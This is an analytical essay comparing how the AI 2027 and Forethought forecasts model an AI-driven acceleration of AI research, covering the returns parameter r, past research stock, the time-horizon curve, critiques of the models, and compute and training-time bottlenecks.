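The staff don't use the AIs they build in this thought experiment. The multiplier is the speed-up those AIs would give if the company put them to work. Each doubling of the research stock produces r doublings of the multiplier, so for any two milestones:

r = log(m₂/m₁) ÷ log(K₂/K₁)

If r is 2, for example, doubling the stock quadruples the multiplier. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but AI now does research four times faster, so the doubling takes half as long.

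AI 2027 has the stock rise from 10 to 15 years between an AI that matches OpenBrain's median researcher and one that matches its best. That is 0.585 doublings. The multiplier rises about fivefold, or 2.32 doublings, and 2.32/0.585 is about 4. The later steps give lower values:

| Step | Research stock (human-only years) | Rise in multiplier | r | Doubling ratio b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher to SAR | 10 to 15 | 5-fold | 4.0 | 0.60 |
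| SAR to SIAR | 15 to 34 | 10-fold | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| SIAR to ASI | 34 to 129 | 8-fold | 1.56 | 0.78 |

Although r was not an input, Kokotajlo and Lifland stated a value for it in April 2025. They worked backwards from the first row and gave their median as 4, which they considered high but not wildly different from Davidson's estimates. They cited their survey of researchers for the fivefold rise, but the survey's median answer was 6.25, which would make r 4.5.

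In December 2025, AI Futures Project gave two other values of r, 2.77 and 1.56, with doubling ratios of 0.64 and 0.78. These match the last two rows almost exactly, so the two statements are compatible but describe different parts of the takeoff. Over the whole takeoff, the stock grows from 11 to 129 years and the multiplier from 5 to 2,000, which gives an r of 2.4 and a doubling ratio of 0.67. This is close to the project's summary that each doubling took roughly 66% as long as the last.

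### Why one forecast has several values

Kokotajlo and Lifland took the later multipliers from their survey, whereas a model built on a growth equation would calculate them from r. They used the first step's r only implicitly, to work out how many human-only years the later steps would take, so the later multipliers need not be consistent with that r.

r falls from 4 to 2.8 because the first step includes everything that makes the best researcher better than the median one, a factor of about five, while the second includes only research taste, a factor of 3.25. The fall is not due to ideas getting harder to find, since the amount of research needed for each jump in ability follows the same rule in both steps. If each jump had still been worth a factor of five, r would have stayed at 4.

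In the last step, they did lower the returns deliberately, and they did it twice. Their first estimate, 1.25 jumps with an 18-fold rise in the multiplier, would have kept r at 2.8. Lengthening the step to 1.5 jumps lowers r to 2.4, and cutting the rise in the multiplier to eightfold lowers it to 1.7. The rest of the fall to 1.56 comes from using the simulation's median of 95 human-only years instead of the 80 that the formula gives. (The supplement explains the longer step by saying that r will be increasing. This must be a slip, because rising returns would make the step shorter.)

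All these values depend on the guess of 5 human-only years from the median researcher to the best. The table compares it with the supplement's alternative of 10 years and with 25, the top of its 80% interval, using the same multipliers and the median size for the final jump:

| Years from median researcher to SAR | r up to SAR | r from SAR to SIAR | r from SIAR to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
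| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Doubling the first guess ends the acceleration in the final step. If the guess is above about 22 years, as it is in about one simulation run in eight, progress slows even earlier, between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher. So AI 2027 assumes an r above one in its median case but not in every run, and the runs with a low r help explain why its upper tail extends beyond 2100.

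The initial stock of 10 years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a quick estimate, matters just as much. If it were 20 years, the same five years of research would increase the stock by a quarter, and r for the first step would be 7.2. If it were 5 years, r would be 2.3.

The acceleration is also uneven. Between milestones, the multiplier grows exponentially with the research done, so each doubling takes the same amount of research and half as much time as the last. Ideas get harder to find only at the milestones. One doubling of the multiplier takes 1.7 human-only years before the superhuman researcher, 5.7 after it, and 32 after the superintelligent researcher. With the median inputs, the last doubling before the superhuman researcher takes 36 days and the next one takes 60. There is little reason to expect the multiplier to grow more slowly once AI overtakes the best human researcher, so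 this is a side effect of how the model interpolates between milestones. Over the whole takeoff, doublings still shorten from about 90 days to 8.

### The missing diminishing returns

The separate timelines model, which covers the years before the superhuman coder, treated the multiplier differently. It implicitly assumed that exponential growth in software efficiency would not get harder to sustain, so if AI doubled the speed of research and never improved again, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. AI Futures Project, which had not realised that the model made this assumption, acknowledged it in December 2025.

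An example with Davidson and Houlden's median β of 0.25 shows why it is wrong. Suppose a company hires people and buys chips fast enough for software to double every three months. Then AI permanently doubles the speed of its research. The company makes twice as much progress at first, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner:

| Time since AI doubled the speed of research | Lead over a company without AI, old assumption | Lead with β = 0.25 |
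|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 10 months |
| Very long | Unlimited | 12 months |

The lead is limited because doubling all later research eventually only doubles S^β. With β = 0.25, software is then 2^4, or 16, times better than it would have been. The company would have made those four doublings in a year anyway. To get further ahead, it needs AI that keeps improving.

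The takeoff model avoids this mistake because its human-only years already allow for harder problems.

AI Futures Project's newer forecast puts the superhuman coder about five years later than its old one did. The project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI that helps with research before that milestone. The effect is smaller partly because the new forecast adds diminishing returns and partly because it uses lower estimates of how much such AI helps. The mistake of leaving out diminishing returns therefore made the old forecast's date for the superhuman coder too early, but it did not make the takeoff that follows too fast.

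### The time-horizon curve

The most detailed public criticism of AI 2027's numbers concerns another kind of acceleration. In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a critique of the timelines model. Among the main things titotal criticized was the model's curve for AI's time horizon. The time horizon is METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI can usually complete, based on how long those tasks take people. AI 2027 used the horizon at which AI succeeds 80% of the time.

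The timelines model gave 45% of its weight to a version in which each doubling of the horizon requires 10% less growth in the logarithm of effective compute than the last. Infinitely many doublings then require only ten times as much growth as the first. If effective compute grows at a constant exponential rate and the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

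This would happen even if AI did no research. The returns parameter, r, describes how quickly research improves software, whereas the horizon curve describes what AI can do with a given amount of effective compute. Someone could accept the curve and still believe that r is below one, or reject it and believe that r is 4.

Titotal pointed out that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whether AI can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond tasks. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) answers that a lower starting horizon should come with a slower first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on what AI can already do. This is a reasonable way to use the curve, but it makes the date depend entirely on the current doubling time and the 10% figure, which is a guess.

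Lifland gives two reasons to expect a curve of this shape. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve must eventually become vertical. Long tasks also depend largely on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns to manage a four-month project has learned much of what it needs for a longer one. Both reasons support an eventual bend better than they support a steady 10% from now on. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of each doubling without looking at what his answers implied, he found the model's curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones.

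In AI Futures Project's newer model, changing only the size of the bend can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The note's author suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to settle the bend's size.

Titotal also ran the timelines model backwards and found that it gave past AI a research speed multiplier below one, which would mean that AI had slowed research down. This happened because of a bug in how the code calculated intermediate multipliers. At the halfway point to the superhuman coder, the code used 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above one, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87.

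Correcting this made the median date for the superhuman coder nine months later. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted other corrections. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The takeoff model raises its multiplier in a similar way, but the correction would hardly matter there. Halfway between multipliers of 5 and 25, it lowers the multiplier from 11.2 to 10.8. Titotal's criticisms therefore give good reason to doubt that the takeoff would have begun in 2027, but have little bearing on how fast it would go.

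### Efficiency and new abilities

Kokotajlo and Lifland knew their r of 4 was higher than Davidson's estimates of 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in 2025. They think the disagreement is mainly about how to count new abilities.

Davidson starts with efficiency, for example how much less compute the algorithms of 2025 need to match a model from 2015. The reverse measure is how much more compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match a model from 2025. This second number could be far larger, because old methods may improve very little with more compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best computer programs. They therefore think Forethought should have multiplied r by more than 2 to account for gains in ability.

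Five years earlier, Hernandez and Brown (2020) had made a similar argument in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, OpenAI's study of image recognition. They argued that counting how much less compute it takes to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, misses most of the progress, because scaling up earlier systems to match it would have taken vastly more compute. Efficiency at a task might therefore often improve fastest before any AI can do the task. But they warned that such comparisons sometimes produce an astronomical number that may not mean much.

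A more recent experiment supports the claim that the direction of measurement matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extended the trend from its comparison of the Transformer with the older LSTM, and added other improvements made between 2012 and 2023. Total progress was only about 20-fold (4.3 doublings) for a small training run of 10^16 operations, but 3,360-fold (11.7 doublings) at the scale of 2023's models.

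So someone who measured progress only on small, old models would count fewer than half of the doublings. But most of the difference comes from increased compute, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing its compute.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that measuring algorithms against old methods can create the appearance of progress. Suppose a company trains ever larger Transformers using mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the network at a time. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout. Both measurements are correct, even though the company has discovered nothing new since it adopted the technique. A large gain over the methods of 2015 is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers in 2027 would find another one.

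A more basic problem is that r depends on research labour, not training compute. If no amount of compute would let an old algorithm match a new one, the gain in compute efficiency is infinite, but the new AI does not do research infinitely fast. AI 2027 itself gives a superhuman researcher a multiplier of 25. Carlsen could never match the best chess program, but that does not show how much the program would speed up development of the next one.

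Epoch AI's chess study tests that point fairly directly, because converting gains in strength into extra computing time amounts to measuring upwards in small steps. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, yet the estimate of λ/β was only 0.83. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be above one, and chess may be a poor guide to AI research, which has far more left to discover. But the example shows that a program can greatly exceed human ability without high returns to improving it.

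Forethought's factor of 2 could still be too low. It relies partly on small machine learning experiments and partly on differences between people, and neither can show what happens when AI gains an ability that no researcher has. But the factor would have to be much higher to explain the whole disagreement. With Forethought's other adjustments unchanged, an r of 4 would require a factor of about 6.7, and an r of 2.77 would require about 4.6. Forethought's evidence suggested a range from 1.7 to 2.5. AI 2027's lowest r, 1.56, would require a factor of 2.6, only slightly above that range.

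AI Futures Project later acknowledged that Forethought's adjustment for ability brings the two methods closer together. It still objects to measuring every gain as an increase in the number of parallel workers, and considers research taste a more natural unit. This objection is fair, since better judgement about experiments differs from having more staff. But taste still has to be measured, and AI 2027's only measurement of it came from eight people comparing researchers within the human range.

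Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect r to be lower than either forecast assumes, near or below one once experiment compute and data are included. If r starts above one, Erdil and Barnett expect it to fall below one before software becomes even ten times more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that compute and data limits matter but thought r would probably stay well above one.

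Kokotajlo and Lifland derived their r of 4 from five years of human research and a fivefold rise in the multiplier. The argument about new abilities helps explain why they were comfortable with that value, but they did not derive it from that argument. A better test would take models trained with the same amount of compute in different years and measure how much each speeds up the same research team. Dividing the doublings of that speed-up by the doublings of the research stock would give r directly, without anyone deciding how much compute a new ability is worth.

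## Giving each forecast the other's value of r

AI 2027 puts r at about 4, and Forethought's median is 1.2. Swapping the two values shows how much of the difference between the forecasts comes from r. Neither team published the calculations below, which apply the formulas from the earlier sections to each team's numbers. Changing r greatly changes the takeoff within either forecast. But r explains less of the gap between them than this suggests, because the forecasts also assume different amounts of past human research.

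### AI 2027 with a lower r

The simplest place to start is the superhuman AI researcher, when AI has taken over all of the research. AI 2027 gives it a multiplier of 25 and a research stock of 15 human-only years, and superintelligence a multiplier of 2,000. If the multiplier grows as the research stock to the power r, the time between them is:

time = (15/25) · (1 − g^(1−r))/(r − 1)

Here g is how many times larger the stock has to become. For Forethought's r of 1.2, the calculation goes as follows:

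1. The multiplier has to rise from 25 to 2,000, or 80-fold.
2. The stock therefore has to grow 80^(1/1.2) = 38.5-fold, from 15 to 578 human-only years.
3. The time is 0.6 × (1 − 38.5^(−0.2))/0.2 = 0.6 × 2.59, or 1.55 years.

| r | Stock when the multiplier reaches 2,000 (human-only years) | Years until the multiplier reaches 2,000 | Years to do AI 2027's 114 human-only years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
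| 4 | 45 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 134 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1.2 | 578 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3,600 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| AI 2027's published medians | 129 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

If r stays at 4 throughout, superintelligence arrives ten weeks after the superhuman researcher, less than half the published time. Kokotajlo and Lifland used lower returns for the later steps, so a constant r of about 2.2 fits their result best. They also say that r = 2 is within both teams' uncertainty, and the table's result at that value nearly matches their forecast.

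With Forethought's r of 1.2, this part of the takeoff takes more than three times as long as in AI 2027. Adding the published 0.3 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher brings the total to almost two years, whereas the three published medians add up to nine months.

The last two columns differ because a lower r can mean two things. Superhuman ability might take more research to reach, in which case the third column applies and the company has to continue until the multiplier is 2,000. Or AI 2027 might be right that superintelligence takes 19 + 95 = 114 human-only years of further work, but wrong about how much each gain in ability speeds up research. Then the last column applies, and the company reaches superintelligence in about a year and a half even if r is 0.8, with a final multiplier of only about 140.

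These calculations assume that r changes only after the superhuman researcher arrives. If r had been 1.2 since AI matched OpenBrain's median researcher, the fivefold rise in the multiplier before the superhuman researcher arrived would have increased the stock from 10 years to 38, instead of to 15. Starting from a stock of 38 years, the 80-fold rise takes about four years.

### Forethought with an r of 4

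AI 2027's value of r is 4, just above Forethought's range, which ends at 3.6. Forethought's other inputs can stay at their middle values: an eightfold initial speed-up, p = 0.3 and a ceiling 11 years of AI progress away.

If r stayed at 4, each doubling of software would take 14% less time than the last. The first takes 11.4 days, so infinitely many would fit into 2.6 months, and software would reach any ceiling by then. An r of 3.6, which Forethought does allow, gives 2.7 months.

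In the simulation r falls as software approaches the ceiling, but this hardly helps:

| AI progress at the recent pace | Time with r = 1.2 | Time with r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 years | 2.2 years | 2.7 months |
| 10 years | Practically never | 2.7 months |

With r = 4, the seven years of progress between the first row and the last take three days. At the fastest point, software doubles in under ten minutes. Only the last one or two doublings are slow, because r is close to zero by then. If the ceiling is instead 6 or 16 years away, everything except the last two doublings still takes less than three months.

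The doubling rule sets no minimum time for running an experiment or training a model. This doesn't matter at r = 1.2, where every doubling takes at least eight days, but at r = 4 it matters more than anything else in the model, so the ten-minute doublings shouldn't be read as a forecast. AI 2027 avoids the problem by lowering its returns on the way to superintelligence and stopping there.

### What sets the length of the takeoff

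The returns parameter does not determine how long the first doubling takes. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden point out that doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. With r = 4, ten years of progress takes almost eleven months if the initial speed-up is twofold, 2.7 months if it is eightfold, and about 20 days if it is 32-fold.

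A high enough starting speed can therefore make up for an r below one. In Forethought's model, an r of 0.8 with a 32-fold speed-up produces three years of AI progress in 6.7 months. That is slightly faster than the median case, in which r is 1.2 and progress accelerates at first.

The same thing happens in AI 2027's calculation if the superhuman researcher's multiplier varies across its 90% interval of 8 to 139 and the later multipliers change in proportion. These are the times for the 80-fold rise:

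| Superhuman researcher's multiplier | r = 4 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6 years | 4.9 years | 19 years |
| 25 | 0.19 years | 1.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 139 | 0.03 years | 0.28 years | 1.1 years |

Someone who expects slowing progress and a multiplier of 139 should expect a shorter takeoff than someone who expects accelerating progress and a multiplier of 25. So even a conclusive argument that r is below one would not rule out a takeoff of about a year.

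The evidence about starting speed is no better than the evidence about r. A LessWrong commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to Forethought's speed-up estimate come from asking five lab employees to guess. AI 2027 relies partly on the same five people, so any error in their guesses would affect both forecasts.

### How much research came before

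The time in the formula is proportional to the research stock divided by the multiplier, so the stock matters as much as the multiplier. For AI 2027, this ratio is 15/25, or 0.6 years. Forethought doesn't state a research stock, but its other numbers imply one.

When a constant staff works on fixed chips, software grows at a rate of 1/(βK), where K is the research stock, measured in years of that staff's work. Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months, a continuous growth rate of 2.77 a year, and its median β is 0.25. K is then 1/(0.25 × 2.77), or about 1.4 years. At a speed-up of 8, that much work takes 0.18 years, less than a third of AI 2027's 0.6. Forethought's takeoff starts with a lower multiplier, but the multiplier rises faster.

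A stock of 1.4 years is plausible even for a field that is decades old, because it measures past work in years of today's effort, and effort has grown very quickly. If effort doubles every year, all past work adds up to 1.4 years at the current rate. It would add up to ten years if effort had grown by only about 10% a year. AI research has grown much faster than that, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of ten years, which they call a quick estimate, looks too high.

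This also affects their r of 4, which assumes that five more years of research increase the stock by only half. If the stock is 1.4 years, the same five years more than quadruple it, and the same fivefold rise in the multiplier gives an r of about 1.1. If software doubled every six months instead of every three, the implied stock would be 2.9 years and r would be 1.6.

Much of the apparent disagreement about r may therefore be a disagreement about the stock. The smaller stock is also an estimate, which depends on Forethought's conversion of ability into labour and on its guess for p. But a forecaster who accepts AI 2027's five-year guess and Forethought's recent pace of progress has no reason to believe that r is 4.

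The forecast with higher returns also has the larger stock, so the two differences almost cancel. In Forethought's median run, the multiplier takes 8.2 months to rise from 8 to 2,000. AI 2027's medians give about 8 months for the same rise, which includes most of the last step to the superhuman researcher.

### Different starting points and endpoints

That near-match seems hard to reconcile with Davidson and Houlden's comparison. They place AI 2027 towards the aggressive end of their range, and their rough calculation puts the chance of an intelligence explosion faster than its median scenario at about 20%.

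The first table gives a similar figure. With AI 2027's stock and multipliers, r has to exceed about 2.2 to give a time shorter than the published 0.46 years, and 23% of Forethought's range for r lies above that. But this calculation keeps a research stock that is inconsistent with Forethought's numbers, so the agreement is at least partly luck.

A better explanation is that a multiplier of 2,000 is not the same as superintelligence. AI 2027 defines superintelligence by ability at every cognitive task, whereas Forethought counts years of AI progress and sets no such endpoint. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that allows a rough conversion from years of progress to ability. Six years of progress, or a millionfold increase in effective compute, might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent researchers that think four times faster.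 Each would exceed the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

AI 2027's superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human. Its superintelligence is one and a half times that distance further on, which makes five gaps in all, though part of the distance represents breadth of ability rather than height. If ability keeps rising in proportion, five gaps take ten years of progress. Forethought puts the chance of ten years of progress in one year at about 20%, and its median run practically never gets that far because it comes too close to the ceiling.

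So the forecasts match on how soon AI research could become 2,000 times faster but differ on how capable the AIs would be by then. AI 2027 predicts that the research will have produced superintelligence. By Greenblatt's conversion, Forethought's median run has made a little over three years of progress at that point. That puts its AIs between one and two gaps above the best human, which is below even AI 2027's superintelligent researcher.

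The two forecasts also start with AIs of different ability. Each copy of ASARA is only as good as the researchers it replaces, while each copy of AI 2027's superhuman researcher is as good as the company's best researcher, whom Davidson and Houlden expect to be worth much more than 30 average ones. Comparing ASARA's eightfold speed-up with the superhuman researcher's 25-fold speed-up would therefore make Forethought's forecast look more cautious than it is, so the eight-month comparison starts both forecasts at a multiplier of 8.

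An eightfold speed-up may not mean the same thing in both forecasts. Forethought measures speed-up against the pace of software progress between 2020 and 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it against what OpenBrain's projected 2027 staff could do without AI. The two baselines match only if that staff, which is larger but works on harder problems, would have kept up the earlier pace. If it would have fallen behind, an eightfold speed-up over the earlier pace is more than eightfold on AI 2027's scale, and Forethought's takeoff starts further along than the comparison assumes.

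## Checking whether experiment compute or training time stops the acceleration

The rule that progress accelerates when r is above one assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, and that every improvement speeds up research as soon as it is found. If labour cannot replace experiments, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go, and progress eventually slows down however high r was at the start. Training delays lengthen a takeoff but don't stop the acceleration.

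### How well labour replaces experiments

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company will use more compute per researcher. If it uses about 20% more, the elasticity is 2, and labour and compute are substitutes. If it uses only 7% more, the elasticity is 0.7 and they are complements, so plenty of one is little help without the other. Davidson and Houlden's Cobb-Douglas formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

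Davidson examined other values in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a more general formula:

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas with equal weights. Lower values of σ make ρ negative.

Let labour L and experiment compute C both equal 1 today, and keep C at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research input R approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4, this limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make research less than six times faster.

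| Labour compared with today | Research speed if ρ = 0 | If ρ = −0.2 | If ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Near the cap, a company is in the same position as one with a constant staff, and each doubling of software takes longer than the last.

Acceleration ends well before that point. In the formula r = λα/β, α is the weight of labour, and when ρ is negative, α falls as labour outgrows compute. If α starts at 0.5 and r at 1.2, r drops below one after labour grows 2.3-fold with ρ = −0.4, 5.4-fold with ρ = −0.2, or 29-fold with ρ = −0.1. Even a starting r of 4 drops below one after 130-fold growth if ρ is −0.4.

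### Erdil and Barnett's case for an early fizzle

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that limited experiment compute is likely to stop the acceleration. They think software progress would be about as likely as not to accelerate if researchers' effort were the only input. But experiments are probably a second input, and AI is the software field in which both experiment compute and efficiency have grown fastest, each by a factor of three to four a year. If this is more than a coincidence, researchers could not have made the same progress without the additional compute.

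They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they borrowed one from American manufacturing. There, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4. They conclude that a software explosion with the same elasticity would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. After that, the company would have to buy more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only if it were already used throughout the supply chain.

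Davidson was not sure where the "less than tenfold" figure came from, but the falling weight of labour leads to the same figure. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at the start, any initial r below about 1.8 falls below one before software improves tenfold.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries, laboratory equipment and coding assistants have already automated large parts of research without any explosion. This is weaker evidence, since people still did the remaining work and could have been the bottleneck. Erdil and Barnett admit that all their evidence is low quality and does not rule out an elasticity of one or more, but they think a software explosion is unlikely by default.

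### What factories leave out

Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. In the data behind factory-based estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion could raise it by several factors of ten. Factories also added labour by hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. Smarter researchers can design better experiments and stop hopeless ones early, which has no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

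He adds that estimates over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities. An elasticity of one fits long-run growth fairly well. One explanation for the difference, from Jones, is that a company can do little with a sudden influx of workers until it has redesigned its production around them. Redesigning a factory takes years, but Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That is possible, but finding out which new research methods work could itself require experiments.

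Davidson gives more weight to another reason for expecting a higher elasticity: the caps seem too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers, if a company had them today, would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. They could improve every part of the system at once, invent better algorithms and learn more from each run. Davidson based this on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning, so it is informed judgement rather than measurement. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

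His best guess for ρ was between −0.2 and 0. After allowing for the bottleneck, he estimated a 10–40% chance that effective compute rises 100,000-fold in under a year without more chips.

### Two opposite estimates from AI companies

Data from AI companies could in principle replace the comparison with factories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated each company's headcount, wages, research compute and chip rental prices, then measured how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

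Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, the two would be good substitutes, and there would be no cap. Progress would accelerate in the long run if λ/β were above one, which is easier to meet than the condition that r is above one.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This lowered the estimated elasticity to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. With any elasticity below one, the model allows an explosion only if β is negative, and human researchers could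 then produce one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The estimates differ depending on whether they use the price of raw compute or the price of an experiment as large as the companies' biggest training runs. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Raw compute was becoming much cheaper relative to wages, so by the first measure they seemed to be replacing labour with compute. But the biggest training runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting more expensive probably cannot do without it.

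The data are too poor to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu's only data on research compute was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. That regression also uses training compute twice, first to calculate the research compute to be explained and then as part of the explanation. This makes a close fit likely whatever the true elasticity is, so explaining 98% of the variation is not good evidence for this version.

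Whitfill and Wu see one argument for the second version, which is that adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate if the baseline were correct. The double use of training compute weakens this argument too. Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff and treat all labour as equally good, so neither estimate covers the smarter researchers that Davidson's case depends on.

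### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an experiment. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software then increases both labour and experiments, the two inputs to research. When both double, total research input doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them, so there is no cap and progress accelerates if λ/β is above one. Davidson and Houlden's median values give a λ/β of 2.4.

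But companies have used greater efficiency to train better models, and they may need to test ideas on models close to the size of their best one. Each large experiment then takes the same share of the company's chips as before, so greater efficiency does not let the company run more of these experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their second version.

Davidson replies that software progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, since the research workforce was growing quickly at the same time and could have made up for a moderate shortage of experiments.

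OpenAI's work on GPT-4 also suggests that small experiments can be enough. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of the model's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new method will work there. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small runs and grew with scale, so a company that tested only small models could have underrated the Transformer.

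Some research might avoid large experiments entirely. Eth and Davidson suggest prompting and scaffolding, and more speculatively a return to AI that programmers design explicitly rather than train. The company needs only one of these routes to work, but a route with little room for improvement cannot sustain the acceleration for long.

AI 2027 answers the compute objection similarly, saying that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. It points out that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress since 2020. This shows that researchers can get more out of a chip, but they made those gains while their supply of chips was growing, so the gains are weak evidence about what researchers could do with a fixed supply.

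### The shortest takeoff that a cap allows

Neither forecast includes a cap on the acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for scarce compute in their multipliers, which is partly why a superhuman coder makes research only five times faster. Davidson and Houlden give compute half the weight in research, and they lower r because the supply of chips stops growing. But their formula sets ρ to zero, which still lets labour replace experiments without limit. Davidson thinks that value is probably slightly too high.

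A cap sets a minimum length for each takeoff. AI 2027's requires 118 human-only years of research. In Forethought's median case, three years of AI progress means 24 doublings of software, which multiply the research stock 64-fold, from 1.4 years to 92. That is 91 human-only years of new research. Dividing these amounts by the cap gives the shortest possible times:

| ρ | Elasticity | Maximum speed-up | AI 2027's takeoff | Forethought's three years of AI progress |
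|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 21 years | 16 years |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 1.2 years | 11 months |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 0 | 1 | None | No minimum | No minimum |

The real times would be longer, because AI would not reach its maximum speed on the first day. Fitting AI 2027's research into one year requires a cap of at least 118, which means an elasticity of about 0.87 or more.

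The economic estimates that Davidson cites put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. If they applied to AI research, they would rule out AI 2027's one-year takeoff. Davidson's own range is −0.2 to 0, and only some values in it allow such a takeoff. He concludes that compute is unlikely to block the early stages of an explosion, because values in this range give similar results until labour has grown by several factors of ten. But when labour has grown a thousandfold, research is three times slower with ρ = −0.2 than with ρ = 0, which is a large difference for a forecast of about a year.

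The caps also depend on the weights. If compute has a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the cap for ρ = −0.2 rises from 32 to 98. The caps could also be too low for AI 2027 in particular, because its last two multipliers, 250 and 2,000, come from better research taste. An AI that chooses better experiments learns more from each chip, which resembles having more compute as well as more labour. It is unclear how much better than people any AI could become at choosing experiments.

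Newer theoretical work has not settled this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from people, but leaves out the possibility that a shortage of experiment compute prevents the explosion.

The condition for acceleration is easier to meet if AI also automates research in other sectors, as in Davidson and colleagues' 2026 growth model. In that model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

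### Training each new model

A better training method does not help until the company has used it to train a model. The largest training runs take about three months, which seems to make it hard for an explosion to finish in less than a year.

Training can become faster, though. Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month training run and a 30-fold gain in efficiency. The company could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. It would also have more reason to hurry than companies do today, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Meanwhile, it could improve existing models with better scaffolding or short additional training.

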